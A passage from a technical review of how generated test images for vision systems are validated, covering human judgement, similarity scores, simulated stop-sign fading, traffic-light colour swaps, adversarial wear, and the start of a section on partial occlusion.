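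Researchers also use the words differently. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) count a picture as invalid if it contains unrealistic features, which mixes validity with plausibility. Weissl and colleagues ask people about the label and about realism separately, but they regard cartoon-like pictures as arguably invalid even if the object is recognisable. To interpret a claim that 90% of a method's pictures are valid, the reader needs to know what question people answered.

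When a test for an object detector alters one object, people have to judge that object as well as the scene. If an edit blends a stop sign into the hedge behind it, the result is still a realistic picture of a street.

### Why generators produce unfair tests

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators against image classifiers and collected the pictures they misclassified. The pictures were variants of handwritten digits, photographed house numbers or, for ImageNet, pizzas. The researchers then paid 220 people to say what the pictures showed. Two people judged each picture, and pictures were dropped if the two disagreed about their validity.

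The generators DeepXplore and DLFuzz both change pixels directly. DLFuzz's changes were too small for people to notice, and people accepted at least 96% of its pictures on every dataset. DeepXplore's were rougher, and changing the brightness could leave a picture almost completely white or black.

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values from which a generative model produces its pictures. The model is trained to generate pictures from certain combinations of values, and combinations in the gaps between them produce nonsense or an object of another class. On house numbers, people accepted 90% of Sinvad's pictures as valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. Feature Perturbations keeps the model's values within the range seen in training, and all 20 of its pizza pictures still showed pizzas.

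DeepJanus converts a digit into an outline made of curves and then moves the curves. This suits handwriting, where 93% of its valid pictures kept their label. The share fell to 9% for house numbers, which also have colour, texture and background that the outline leaves out. Across all five generators, an average of only 38% of valid house-number pictures kept their label.

### How well automatic validators agree with people

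Having people check thousands of pictures is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short code and then reconstructs the picture from it. The network trains on the same images as the classifier, so it reconstructs similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator rejects any picture whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

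The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average. A rule that accepted every picture would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way, because most of the pictures were valid. By the paper's counts, people rejected only 95 of the 914 pictures on which both assessors agreed. DAIV rejected 40 of those 95, and SelfOracle rejected 29.

The results for DeepXplore's handwritten digits were even worse. Both validators accepted all 18 pictures that people rejected. Of the 75 that people accepted, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle rejected 60. DeepXplore had added faint noise to the original digits' pure black background. People ignored the noise, but the autoencoders' training images contained nothing like it.

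On ImageNet, by contrast, the validators accepted every image, including six that people had rejected. ImageNet photographs are so varied that an autoencoder trained on them can reconstruct almost any texture, even when the textures don't form an object. Street photographs are also varied, so validators of this kind may have the same weakness there. They also don't check whether the label is still correct, because an autoencoder can reconstruct a sign altered from "100" to "10" as well as it can the original.

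### Better models make bad tests more costly

Riccio and Tonella mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which the pictures that caused failures were more often invalid when the classifier was good than when it was poor. This result can be expected from simple arithmetic.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 variants and doesn't notice that 50 of them now show a different class of object from the one on their label. Two detectors name the new class correctly in those 50, so the tester wrongly records 50 failures for each. On the other 950 variants, the weak detector makes 200 real errors and the strong one makes 10. The tester's mistakes therefore account for 20% of the weak detector's 250 recorded failures and 83% of the strong one's 60. Bad labels at a rate that hardly mattered for the detectors of 2019 could cause most of the recorded failures of a current one.

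### From 87 wrong answers to 37 usable tests

Maryam and colleagues counted how many pictures passed each check. They compared three types of generator: variational autoencoders, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real. They tested each generator on five tasks, and 364 people judged the pictures that caused wrong answers.

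One of the tasks used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. With the diffusion model and the larger of two initial step sizes, the search produced a wrong answer for all 87 usable seeds. People judged 54 of the 87 pictures valid, and 37 of those 54 still showed the original class:

37 / 87 = (54 / 87) × (37 / 54) = 0.62 × 0.69 = 0.43

So 43% of the apparent failures were usable. The share varied enormously with the generator and the task, as these results for the larger step size show:

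| Task | Generator | Wrong answers | Judged valid | Also label-preserving | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

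(The paper's text credits diffusion with up to 32 times as many label-preserving CIFAR-10 pictures as the GAN. Its own counts, 37 and 5, give about seven times.)

Two people judged each picture, and the researchers left out those on which the two disagreed. These pictures are counted in the 87 but not in the 54. Some of the 33 missing pictures may therefore have been borderline cases that most people would accept, so the usable share could be somewhat higher than 43%.

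Starting with a smaller step did not help. The same generator gave 78 wrong answers, of which 29 (37%) came from usable pictures. The search doubles its step whenever it gets stuck, so a search that starts with a small step can still end with a large change.

The classifiers were old. The one for CIFAR-10 used VGG, a 2014 design, and had a training accuracy of only 86%. A better classifier would make fewer real errors, so the usable share might well be lower. On the other hand, the diffusion model generated whole pictures from random noise instead of starting from a photograph of a real object. Editing one object in a photograph can preserve labels much better, as the 93% in the experiment by Shetty and colleagues shows. The 43% is a good reason to check labels, but it doesn't estimate how many faded stop signs a tester would have to discard.

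### Limits on the edit

The simplest safeguard is to limit how far an edit can go. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tests a setting that keeps a generator's internal codes closer to typical ones. Without a limit, two assessors accepted 44% of the altered handwritten digits. A moderate limit raised this to 80%, and a tighter one gave 68%. There were only 25 pictures at each setting, so the drop from 80% to 68% is a difference of three pictures. The best setting also differed between datasets, so a tester has to find it again for each new kind of image.

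Riccio and Tonella suggest capping the total distance between the seed image and the variant, because some generators limit only each change and the changes add up. But pixel distance doesn't measure whether the meaning has changed. Removing a zero from "100" changes a small part of a sign, while fading changes every pixel of its paint. A cap strict enough to prevent the removal would also prevent the fading, although only the removal changes the label.

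### Similarity scores

Similarity scores are meant to follow human vision more closely than a count of changed pixels. The best known is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, x and y:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is the variance of its brightness, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures how much the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all patches, and identical pictures score 1.

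Suppose fading halves the contrast of a patch but leaves its average brightness, μ, unchanged. The terms with μ cancel out, and the SSIM score is (2 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The original SSIM uses only brightness, so repainting a red traffic light an equally bright green would leave the score close to 1. LPIPS, a newer measure, compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from the two pictures.

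Wotawa, Klampfl and Jahaj (2021), in *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems*, found little connection between SSIM and recognition. Artificial fog lowered one picture's SSIM to 0.41, but the detector still classified everything in it correctly. Changing individual pixels in another picture lowered its SSIM only to 0.93, but the detector no longer detected the distant objects. They used only five photographs, so this is only an illustration.

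Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*. They had several models repaint 5,182 road signs, then compared the results with the originals. LaMa, an older inpainting model that takes no instructions, mostly erased the sign and continued the background. Text-reading software found the correct number on only 0.2% of LaMa's speed-limit signs, compared with 44.2% for FLUX.1 Fill, a much larger model. LaMa still had the higher SSIM (0.508 against 0.435), so a tester who filtered variants by SSIM would have preferred the pictures with no sign in them.

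*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with human judgement. In it, 346 people rated real photographs and photographs altered by six methods meant to fool a classifier, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real pictures averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the group of participants, and altered ones between −1.69 and −0.52. None of the six methods produced pictures that came close to passing as real, though several had been published as imperceptible.

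Fazlija and colleagues then compared the ratings with 15 similarity scores, including SSIM and LPIPS. None matched people's ratings reliably across all six methods. The most consistent, TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3, where 1 would mean it ordered the pictures as people did. However, participants judged whether a picture looked modified, which has more to do with plausibility than with whether the label still applies. For example, a lizard with an odd purple tint looks modified but is still obviously a lizard.

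### Distribution checks and mixed methods

The Fréchet distance is a common score that compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. In *SCOOTER*, it ranked a recolouring method called NCF as the most realistic of the six methods, but people rated NCF the least convincing. It ranked AdvPP, the method people found most convincing, last.

Sample size may explain part of this reversal. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher when there are fewer pictures, and AdvPP had produced about 240 successful ones, compared with about 2,700 for NCF. Either way, the score describes a whole set of pictures, so it can't show whether any one of them is a fair test.

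A company working with Ghobari and colleagues looks for defects in photographs of power-grid equipment. It adds artificial snow to photographs from Korea to test its software for places like Canada. The snow hid the equipment entirely in some of the altered images, and the flakes were implausible in others. To screen such images, Ghobari and colleagues combined 13 scores and asked people to judge only the doubtful cases.

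Their program starts with pairs of original and altered pictures that people have marked as valid or invalid, and learns which combinations of scores go with each label. It then classifies the remaining pairs and keeps only the answers it is confident in. When no confident answers are left, it asks a person to label a few of the remaining pairs, learns from those labels, and tries again. It reached an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9 percentage points higher than two single-score methods given the same amount of human effort.

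The program learns what a valid change looks like for only one kind of image and edit, which is a weakness. Ghobari and colleagues note that thresholds for a single score vary from one dataset to another. A program trained to check images of snow on pylons would need new human judgements before it could check faded paint on road signs.

### Physical-consistency constraints

For objects with a standard design, software can apply the rules of that design when editing an image. Li and colleagues did this for road signs. Their diffusion model receives a short text giving the sign's type and number, a standard drawing of the sign recoloured with the colours measured in the photograph, and the same drawing tilted to match the real sign's angle. The model therefore doesn't have to infer the sign's design, colours or angle, for example when the edit requires a 100 sign seen from the side at dusk.

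During training, two penalties keep the result physically consistent. The colour penalty is

colour penalty = (sum of |a′ − a| + |b′ − b| over the sign's pixels) / (number of pixels in the sign)

where a and b are the colour coordinates of a pixel in the original photograph, and a′ and b′ are those in the repainted one. They belong to a colour system called CIELAB, which stores lightness separately. The penalty leaves lightness out because shade and sunlight change it, while the paint stays the same. The other penalty compares the edges in the two pictures, so that outlines and digits stay sharp and in the right place.

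The text-reading software found the correct number on 91.1% of the signs, compared with 44.2% of those generated by FLUX.1 Fill. Most of the improvement came from the drawings. Removing the two penalties reduced the figure only to 88.9%, but removing one of the two routes by which the drawing reaches the model reduced it to 66.1%.

Even at 91.1%, the software could not confirm the number on about 90 in every 1,000 speed-limit signs. It may have misread some of them. The software's confidence averaged 0.99 for correct numbers and 0.33 for incorrect ones, so a tester could discard most of the bad pictures automatically.

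Li and colleagues built the system to produce training images, and its rules may be too strict for tests of worn signs. The pipeline discards any sign whose colours can't be matched one to one with the official colour scheme. A badly faded sign would probably fail that check, so the model may have learned little about severe fading.

### Models and people as judges

A general-purpose model that accepts images can also rate how real pictures look. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same rating task as their participants. It rated 96% of the real pictures as real and flagged between 89% and 95% of the pictures from four of the altering methods. It flagged only 61% of those from a fifth method, ACA, and 29% of those from AdvPP. People found these two methods among the three most convincing, so GPT-4o did worst where a tester would most need help. But rating nearly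 3,000 pictures with GPT-4o cost about $5, while a study with 50 people cost about £215. Newer models may do better, but a tester would have to check their ratings against people's.

Researchers still use human judgment as the standard for measuring everything else, but human panels need safeguards too. *SCOOTER* participants had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension, and then six hidden attention checks during the study. Of 599 people invited, 346 produced usable ratings. Even then, the participants were young, with a median age of 29, and the researchers could not control which screens they used.

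The wording of the question also matters. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, assessors saw the intended class and judged, yes or no, whether the picture was a valid example of it. *XMutant* (2025), which also tests digit classifiers, asked people to name the digit they saw, so one answer established both validity and the label. The open question is harder for an image to pass, because many people would agree that a pale octagon is a stop sign if someone suggested it, but fewer might name it unprompted.

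Dropping the pictures on which people disagree is also a problem because it removes those closest to the limit of recognition. In Riccio and Tonella's house-number tests, the two assessors disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter of the pictures. Weissl and colleagues instead let people answer "unsure" and report the share of such answers as an ambiguity score. For a series of increasingly faded signs, this score would show how much fading it takes before people start to have trouble recognizing them.

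### Using human sight to set the requirement

Human performance can be used to decide how much alteration a system must tolerate, as well as which altered images are fair tests. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues propose that a perception system should cope with any change that leaves human perception unaffected. A requirement then defines the exact alteration, the range over which the system must handle it, and which outputs should stay the same and which should change with the image.

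Let h(s) be the share of people who name the object correctly at severity s, and let s\* be the highest severity up to which h stays at or above 95%. The system must then satisfy

f(Tₛ(x)) ≈ f(x) for every s from 0 to s\*

where Tₛ is the alteration at severity s. If people recognise a stop sign 100%, 100%, 99%, 97% and 60% of the time at five grades of fading, the detector has to find it at the first four grades. A miss at grade five is not a failure under this rule. The 95% is a choice, and a developer has to justify it.

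Hu and colleagues used a mathematical model of human vision instead of a panel. For one street photograph, the model's limit for invisible random noise was a variance of 0.067. When they added noise with a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed before. Finding the car was an improvement, but it still breaks the requirement, because noise that nobody can see should not change the answer.

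Invisible changes are the easy case because they can't affect what people recognise. For visible changes, Hu and colleagues say that each type needs its own argument. They leave open how to handle a pedestrian's change of clothes, which no simple formula describes, and a shadow that covers part of an object. Fading and partial cover are visible changes to a single object, so measuring h(s) with a panel is safer than relying on a similarity score that *SCOOTER* has shown to match people's judgements poorly.

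Matching human sight is a minimum requirement, and a developer can add stricter ones. People overlook signs at night and in fog, and a car that only matches them will overlook the same signs. But people can't supply the correct answer for pictures they can't read. If the picture is an edited one, testers can still get the answer from the seed image. The test is unfair, though, if the edit has removed all the information that identifies the sign, because even a perfect detector can then only guess from the surroundings.

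An edited photograph tests only the part of a car that interprets camera images. If that part misses a pale sign that people recognise, it has failed its own requirement, even if the car would have stopped because the sign was on its stored map. Lidar may also detect the sign's shape however pale its paint, so a developer could argue that the camera doesn't need to see everything that people see. Whether the whole car is safe depends on how its parts work together, which needs a different test.

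For a fair comparison, people on the panel should also see the picture at the resolution the system receives. Otherwise, they may use details that were missing from the system's input.

### Three hard cases

A picture of a stop sign bleached white but still octagonal is valid and plausible, but its label is in doubt. Road authorities in the United States reserve the octagon for stop signs, so the shape identifies the sign without the red, but it doesn't show whether the camera sees the front or the back. The difference matters because drivers facing the back may not have to stop. If faint letters remain, people can tell the two sides apart, and a detector should be able to as well. If no letters remain, the picture may not show which side it is. A tester can ask a panel to name the object without a hint and keep the variant if nearly everyone says "stop sign".

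**A stop sign wholly covered by snow** is plausible wherever it snows and common in some places. If the snow covers only the face, the octagon still shows, and the case is much like the bleached sign. If the snow has turned the sign into a white lump, nothing in the picture shows that there is a stop sign underneath, so expecting the answer "stop sign" would be unfair.

The picture can still be a useful test if the expected answer changes. Wotawa and colleagues divide their tests into mild changes, after which the system should give the same answer as before, and severe ones, after which it should report an error. Their example of a severe change is a broken lamp that leaves the picture completely black. For the snow-covered sign, a tester could expect the system to report that it can't read a sign here, so that the car slows down. A system that confidently reports an empty roadside would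 then fail.

Suppose local law frees drivers from obeying a stop sign that is too faded to read. That changes what drivers must do, but the metal octagon is still a stop sign, and a perception system's job is to report which objects are present. Drivers on the main road may also still expect cars from the side road to stop. The label should therefore describe the object, and the dataset can record separately whether the sign is legible and whether it has legal force. Whether the image is a fair test of recognition still depends on whether people can identify the sign, not on its legal status.

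## Colour fading and weathering

A stop sign begins to fade as soon as it goes up. Sunlight, especially ultraviolet light, breaks chemical bonds in the pigments, which then absorb less light, so the colour gets paler. The carbon in black paint and the titanium dioxide in white paint hardly fade, while many red pigments lose much of their colour within years. The background of a stop sign can therefore turn pink while its letters stay white. Dirt and oxidation also shift the hue, often towards yellow or brown.

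Signs also have to be readable at night, so their faces contain tiny glass beads or prisms that send light from a car's headlights back towards the car, where ordinary paint would scatter it in all directions. This property, called retroreflectivity, weakens as the surface ages.

### Official limits and a survey of real signs

The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the American rulebook for road signs, limits each colour's daytime chromaticity, a pair of numbers that describes hue and purity but not brightness. For night, it sets minimum levels of retroreflectivity, the light a sign returns relative to the light that reaches it, measured in candelas per lux per square metre. On a red sign with white letters, the white must measure at least 35, the red at least 7, and the white at least three times as much as the red. Yellow and orange signs must measure at least 50 or 75, depending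 on their size and symbols.

The three-to-one rule matters for faded signs because the red is often a transparent layer over white reflective sheeting. As the red fades, more light gets through and the red area can become brighter at night. A sign whose white returns 60 and whose red returns 25 meets both minimums but fails because its white-to-red ratio is only 2.4.

*A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* notes that fading and loss of reflectivity generally occur together. The researchers drove through Columbia, Missouri, with a camera and a lidar, and estimated reflectivity from the strength of the returned laser light. Under their rules, 68 of 462 signs (15%) needed immediate replacement, all because of weak reflection. The software described one of these, a stop sign, as clear and easy to read, but also as faded and washed out. A sign can therefore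 pass a daytime reading test and still be too dim at night.

The 15% is a rough figure. The study converts the corrected laser signal ρ to reflectivity with the formula 392.3ρ − 285.9, which gives an impossible negative value whenever ρ is below 0.73. Three stop signs shown as failures had ρ values of 0.326, 0.534 and 0.539. They were probably very dim, but the formula can't be used to determine how dim.

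### Fading a sign by a chosen amount

To imitate fading, software can mix the sign's present colour with the colour of a badly faded sign. For each pixel of red paint inside the mask, the new colour is

c′ = (1 − s)c + s·f

where c is the original colour, f is the faded colour, measured on an old sign, and s is the severity, from 0 (no change) to 1 (fully faded). The white letters stay outside the mask or get their own faded colour.

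The colours must be blended in linear light, where doubling a number doubles the amount of light it represents. Image files instead use a curved scale that reserves more of the available numbers for dark tones, so the software has to undo the curve, blend the colours and then reapply the curve.

Suppose the fresh red of a stop sign has linear red, green and blue values of (0.40, 0.02, 0.02), and an old sign under the same light has faded to (0.70, 0.40, 0.40). At a severity of 0.25, the green value is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.115. The three severities give these colours:

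| Severity | Linear values | Values stored in the file (0 to 255) | Brightness of letters relative to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.40, 0.02, 0.02 | 170, 39, 39 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.475, 0.115, 0.115 | 183, 95, 95 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.55, 0.21, 0.21 | 196, 126, 126 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.625, 0.305, 0.305 | 207, 150, 150 | 2.0 |

The last column is calculated for white letters with a linear value of 0.75, with the three channels weighted by how bright they look to people. The letters start more than seven times as bright as the background and end only twice as bright. Fading therefore changes the sign's colour and makes the word "STOP" harder to read, and either change could cause a detector to miss the sign.

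Blending the stored numbers directly is a common shortcut, but at a severity of 0.50 it gives (194, 105, 105), close to what the correct method gives at about 0.3. Two testers who both report a severity of 0.50 may therefore have tested signs with quite different amounts of fading.

Equal steps in s also don't look equal. The stored green value rises by 56 in the first step but only 24 in the third, so most of the visible change comes early. A tester looking for the point where a detector fails may need several grades between 0 and 0.25.

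A photograph records both the paint and the light on it, so if half the sign is in shade, the tester has to darken f there as well. Otherwise, the blend lightens the shadow along with the paint, and the sign seems to glow.

### What the blend leaves out

The formula fades the whole red area evenly. Real signs also crack, peel, rust and collect dirt, and part of a sign may fade less because a tree shades it. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a collection of computer-generated German road signs, imitates more of these effects. It splits each sign into black, white, red, orange, yellow, green and blue parts and fades each colour by its own random amount, following the distribution found on real signs, to allow for pigments that age at different rates. A GAN trained on more than 200 worn signs then adds dirt and scratches. The fading within each colour is still even across the sign.

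A blended photograph also can't show lost reflectivity. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that signs stand out against a dark background because they reflect headlights. A worn sign reflects less light, so a night photograph of it differs from a darkened daytime photograph. To test a detector on worn signs at night, a tester needs night photographs and a measurement of the lost reflectivity.

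Rotating the hue of a whole picture tests something different from fading, although it is sometimes treated as a substitute. Fading makes red paler but leaves it more or less red, while a hue rotation replaces it with another strong colour. For example, rotating the fresh red in the table by 180 degrees gives (39, 170, 170), a strong blue-green that sunlight would not produce on a stop sign. The rotation also changes everything around the sign, as artificial fog does.

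### The early colour attacks

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) attacked image classifiers by shifting the hue of every pixel in a picture by one random amount and the saturation by another, leaving the brightness value unchanged. They tried up to 1,000 combinations for each picture, starting with small changes in saturation, and stopped when the classifier's output changed.

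On CIFAR-10, an attack that shifted the colours of pictures reduced the accuracy of a classifier called VGG16 from 93.6% to 5.7%. A second classifier, trained to resist small pixel changes, fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so this training gave it almost no protection against new colours. Training VGG16 on colour-shifted pictures raised its accuracy under attack to 69.1% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures to 89.9%.

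The 5.7% is a worst case over up to 1,000 attempts. A single random hue shift made VGG16 misclassify slightly more than 14% of the pictures, which is a better guide to the effect of an arbitrary colour change. Even this figure is weak evidence about fading, since most random hue shifts look nothing like fading.

Hosseini and Poovendran reasoned that people name objects mainly by shape, so changing the colours should not change the labels, but they didn't ask anyone to label the pictures. Fazlija and colleagues later included their attack in a study of human judgement, where its pictures did not pass as real.

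*The Shape of Events* (2026) avoids the search by rotating the hue of ImageNet pictures in ten fixed steps of 36 degrees and measuring the accuracy of nine models at each step. It also tests the models on greyscale pictures, which separates the effect of losing colour from the effect of having the wrong colour. The greyscale test is more relevant to fading, because a badly faded sign is closer to grey than to a different hue.

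### Real damage and the worst damage a search can find

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, trained a GAN to add realistic damage to pictures of road signs, using 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. They didn't need photographs of the same sign in both conditions, because the network learned what distinguishes one group from the other. It represents damage as a list of numbers, called a style code, and can apply a code to a picture of a clean sign to add fading, cracks, rust, peeling paint or dirt.

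The search starts with a random damage code for which the classifier still classifies the sign correctly. It generates 30 variations of the code, keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and repeats this with a wider range of changes. The search runs for at most 15 rounds, so one sign may need up to 450 pictures. Like a genetic search, it needs only the classifier's outputs.

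Irshad and colleagues used a search to attack eight classifiers. It caused errors on an average of 91% of the signs in a set with 14 classes and 93% in a set with 10. A classifier with ordinary training made errors on only 9.9% of real damaged signs. These results come from different signs, but the gap is large enough to confirm that the failure rate found by a search is a poor guide to how often classifiers fail on worn signs on the road.

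Part of the gap comes from tuning the damage to one classifier. When the researchers tested the other seven classifiers on the same pictures, the average error rate was 45% to 64% on the 14-class set and 28% to 41% on the 10-class set, depending on which classifier the search had used. Much of the generated damage is therefore difficult for classifiers in general.

Some of the generated damage may also be an unfair test, because the researchers capped it at the strength that gave a success rate of about 98%, not at the point where people stopped recognising the signs. In a separate study, 32 people rated the realism of the pictures from 1 to 5. Real signs averaged 4.17 and generated damage 3.66, well above artificial laser beams (2.17) and shadows (1.66). But the participants did not have to name the signs, so it is unknown how many of the damaged signs people could still recognise.

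When the researchers applied the generated damage to half of the training pictures, accuracy on real damaged signs rose from 90.1% to 95.4%, which removed more than half of the errors. General-purpose distortions, such as blur and noise, raised it only to 93.4%. The improvement from generated damage is the strongest evidence that it resembles real damage, because it appeared on real signs. When the researchers searched again for damage that would fool the retrained classifiers, accuracy was still only 50.7% and 36.4% on the two sets.

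It is unknown how much of this is due to colour, because the damage codes combine fading with other kinds of damage. Irshad and colleagues compared their pictures with those of NCF, the recolouring method that did very badly in the study by Fazlija and colleagues. On a version of the Fréchet distance, where lower means closer to real damaged signs, their pictures scored 25.5 and the recoloured ones 37.0. On damaged signs from an outside source, the scores were 71.6 and 89.3. This suggests that changing colour alone misses much of what real damage looks like. But NCF chooses colours to fool a classifier, so blending towards a measured faded colour might do better.

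### Vision-language models and changed colours

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 of these models on 493 photographs. They made nine variants of each photograph by shifting the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in one of three areas: the whole picture, the part the question was about, or the largest part unrelated to the question. The questions had nothing to do with colour, so the right answer never changed. People removed edits that looked unnatural or were too slight to matter.

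A photograph counted as correct only if the model answered correctly on the original and all nine variants. The best model, InternVL2.5-78B, met this standard for 86.2% of the photographs, Gemini 2 Flash for 70.7% and GPT-4o for 46.2%. One wrong answer in a set of ten counts the same as ten wrong answers, so GPT-4o could have answered correctly on as many as 94.6% of the individual pictures. Failures also include photographs where the model was already wrong on the original, an error not caused by changed colours.

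When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score on the same pictures rose to 69.9%, so missing information in the images can't explain all of its earlier errors. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's are considerably stronger, so the scores shouldn't be taken to describe current systems.

*ColorBench* also includes questions that do depend on colour. People named colours correctly 92.0% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the best model. Converting the pictures to greyscale made most colour tasks harder, but for most models it made camouflaged objects easier to find. The camouflage result fits the failures that Shetty and colleagues found.

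*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found that most small models were good at telling colours apart and reading signs in computer-generated traffic scenes, but their accuracy on colours fell almost steadily with distance, while people's stayed high. A model might recognise a stop sign that has faded to pink when it is nearby but miss it farther away, while there is still time to brake gently. Tests should therefore show each level of fading at several distances.

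These experiments show that changed colours and worn surfaces cause errors. None of them fades a single sign in measured steps while leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged, so they don't establish how pale a stop sign has to be before a current detector misses it.

### Models that inspect the signs

In the Missouri study, vision-language models graded the signs. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 941 pictures and tested them on another 412. For each picture, the models had to give five descriptive words for each of four factors: legibility, colour, surface and shape, and surroundings.

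The 300 artificially damaged pictures in the dataset came from a list of effects, which the researchers grouped by factor and severity. The list for colour was as follows:

| Severity | Effect | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | Mild loss of saturation | Natural fading |
| Slight | Warm filter | Oxidation or age |
| Moderate | Strong loss of saturation | Colour in poor lighting |
| Moderate | Hue shift | Distortion from the sensor or weather |
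| Moderate | Lower contrast | Dirt or age |
| Severe | Inverted colours | Chemical or reflective damage |
| Severe | Missing colour channel | Sensor failure or extreme ageing |
| Severe | Bands of altered saturation | Ultraviolet damage or stripped paint |

Of the 300 pictures, 270 received one randomly chosen effect from the lists for the four factors, 20 received two and 10 received three. People then corrected the labels where an effect also changed another factor, for example when a branch hid part of the text.

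These grades are less suitable for testing a detector because the severe effects differ in kind from the slight ones. Inverting the colours turns a red sign blue-green, and a missing colour channel can be a fault in the camera rather than in the sign. If a detector failed only on the severe pictures, the tester still wouldn't know how much fading it can tolerate.

The study scored the models from 0 to 1 by how close their words were in meaning to those people chose. For colour, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT-Video both averaged 0.68 and InternVL averaged 0.48. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, because a wrong description can still get a moderate score. Software that compares meanings often rates opposites such as "faded" and "vivid" as fairly similar, because people use them in similar sentences.

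The software then combined the five factors into a condition index from 0 to 10. Legibility and reflectivity contribute up to 3 points each, colour up to 2, and the other two factors up to 1 each. Very poor legibility or reflectivity triggers replacement on its own, but poor colour does not. The index helps a city decide which signs to replace. It doesn't measure whether a car would recognise them, because the study didn't test any driving system.

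### When colour carries the label

A faded stop sign is still a stop sign, so the expected output stays the same after the edit. A traffic light's colour determines the correct output, so the expected output has to change with the edit.

TigAug, the tool by Lu and colleagues, tests for this. Its colour edit cuts out each red or green light and fills the gap with background. It then changes red to green or green to red, turns the light upside down so that red stays on top, and blends it back into the photograph. Yellow lights are left unchanged. Because the edit changes every red and green light in the picture, two lights for the same lane still match. A "stop, left turn" arrow becomes a "go, left turn" arrow.

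Comparing the two outputs can't reveal a detector that swaps red and green in every picture, but the experiments avoid this problem by measuring mAP against the correct labels.

Turning the traffic light upside down keeps the picture plausible but changes colour and position together. A detector that ignores colour and uses only the position of the lit lamp could therefore pass. To find out which cue the detector uses, a tester would have to change the colour but not the position. This would produce a signal with green at the top, which is useful for diagnosis but is not a fair test of normal driving.

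Lu and colleagues tested four detectors on 36,265 pictures from California and 10,300 from a second collection, with a sixth of each set aside for testing. The five edits to traffic lights reduced mAP by an average of 36.5%, compared with 42.6% for weather effects and 41.8% for camera effects. Of all twelve changes, rotating a vertical light to make it horizontal, or the reverse, had the largest effect, at 63.9%, and shrinking the scene, as if the camera were farther away, had the smallest, at 17.1%. The effect of the colour swap was between these two. The detectors missed lights, reported the wrong state, and sometimes overlooked an unedited light near an edited one.

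The editing probably explains some of the losses. Three graduate students checked the Californian pictures and judged an average of 27.9% unnatural across the twelve changes. For the colour swap and six others, the share was between 32% and 56%. The colour swap went wrong because many of the original boxes were too large, so the software cut out and pasted some of the background as well. When the researchers removed the unnatural pictures, the losses became smaller.

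Retraining with some of the altered pictures raised mAP on altered test pictures by an average of 67.5% and left it about the same on the original photographs. The detectors may have learned to handle unusual lights, or they may partly have learned to cope with traces of the editing. The scores on the original photographs don't show which, because those photographs contain few unusual lights.

Fading can also change a sign's apparent class. In the United States, orange signs warn of roadworks and yellow signs warn of permanent hazards. If an orange sign fades towards yellow, the picture may no longer show which kind it is, so the test should only include levels of fading at which people can still tell the two apart.

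Teaching a system to ignore colour, so that it recognises faded signs, may make it worse at tasks that depend on colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) found signs of this in a robot that had to pick up either a red or a pink object. With ordinary training, the robot succeeded in 65% of trials. After training with simple random colour changes, it succeeded in 50%, and in three quarters of its failures it picked up the object of the wrong colour. There were apparently 40 trials per condition, so the drop amounts to six trials and could be partly due to chance. With a more careful training method, ChromaGuard, the robot succeeded in 82.5% of trials. Its success rate fell to 72.5% under coloured lighting designed to confuse it, and in all the failures under that lighting it picked up the object of the wrong colour.

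## Partial occlusion

When a branch hangs in front of a stop sign, the sign has two outlines. Its visible extent is the part that appears in the photograph, and its full extent also includes the part behind the branch. Researchers call these the modal and amodal extents. Saleh, Szénási and Vámossy (2021), in *Occlusion Handling in Generic Object Detection*, explain that comparing the two masks reveals whether something covers an object, how much of it, and where. The usual measure is the occlusion ratio:

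occlusion ratio = hidden area / full area

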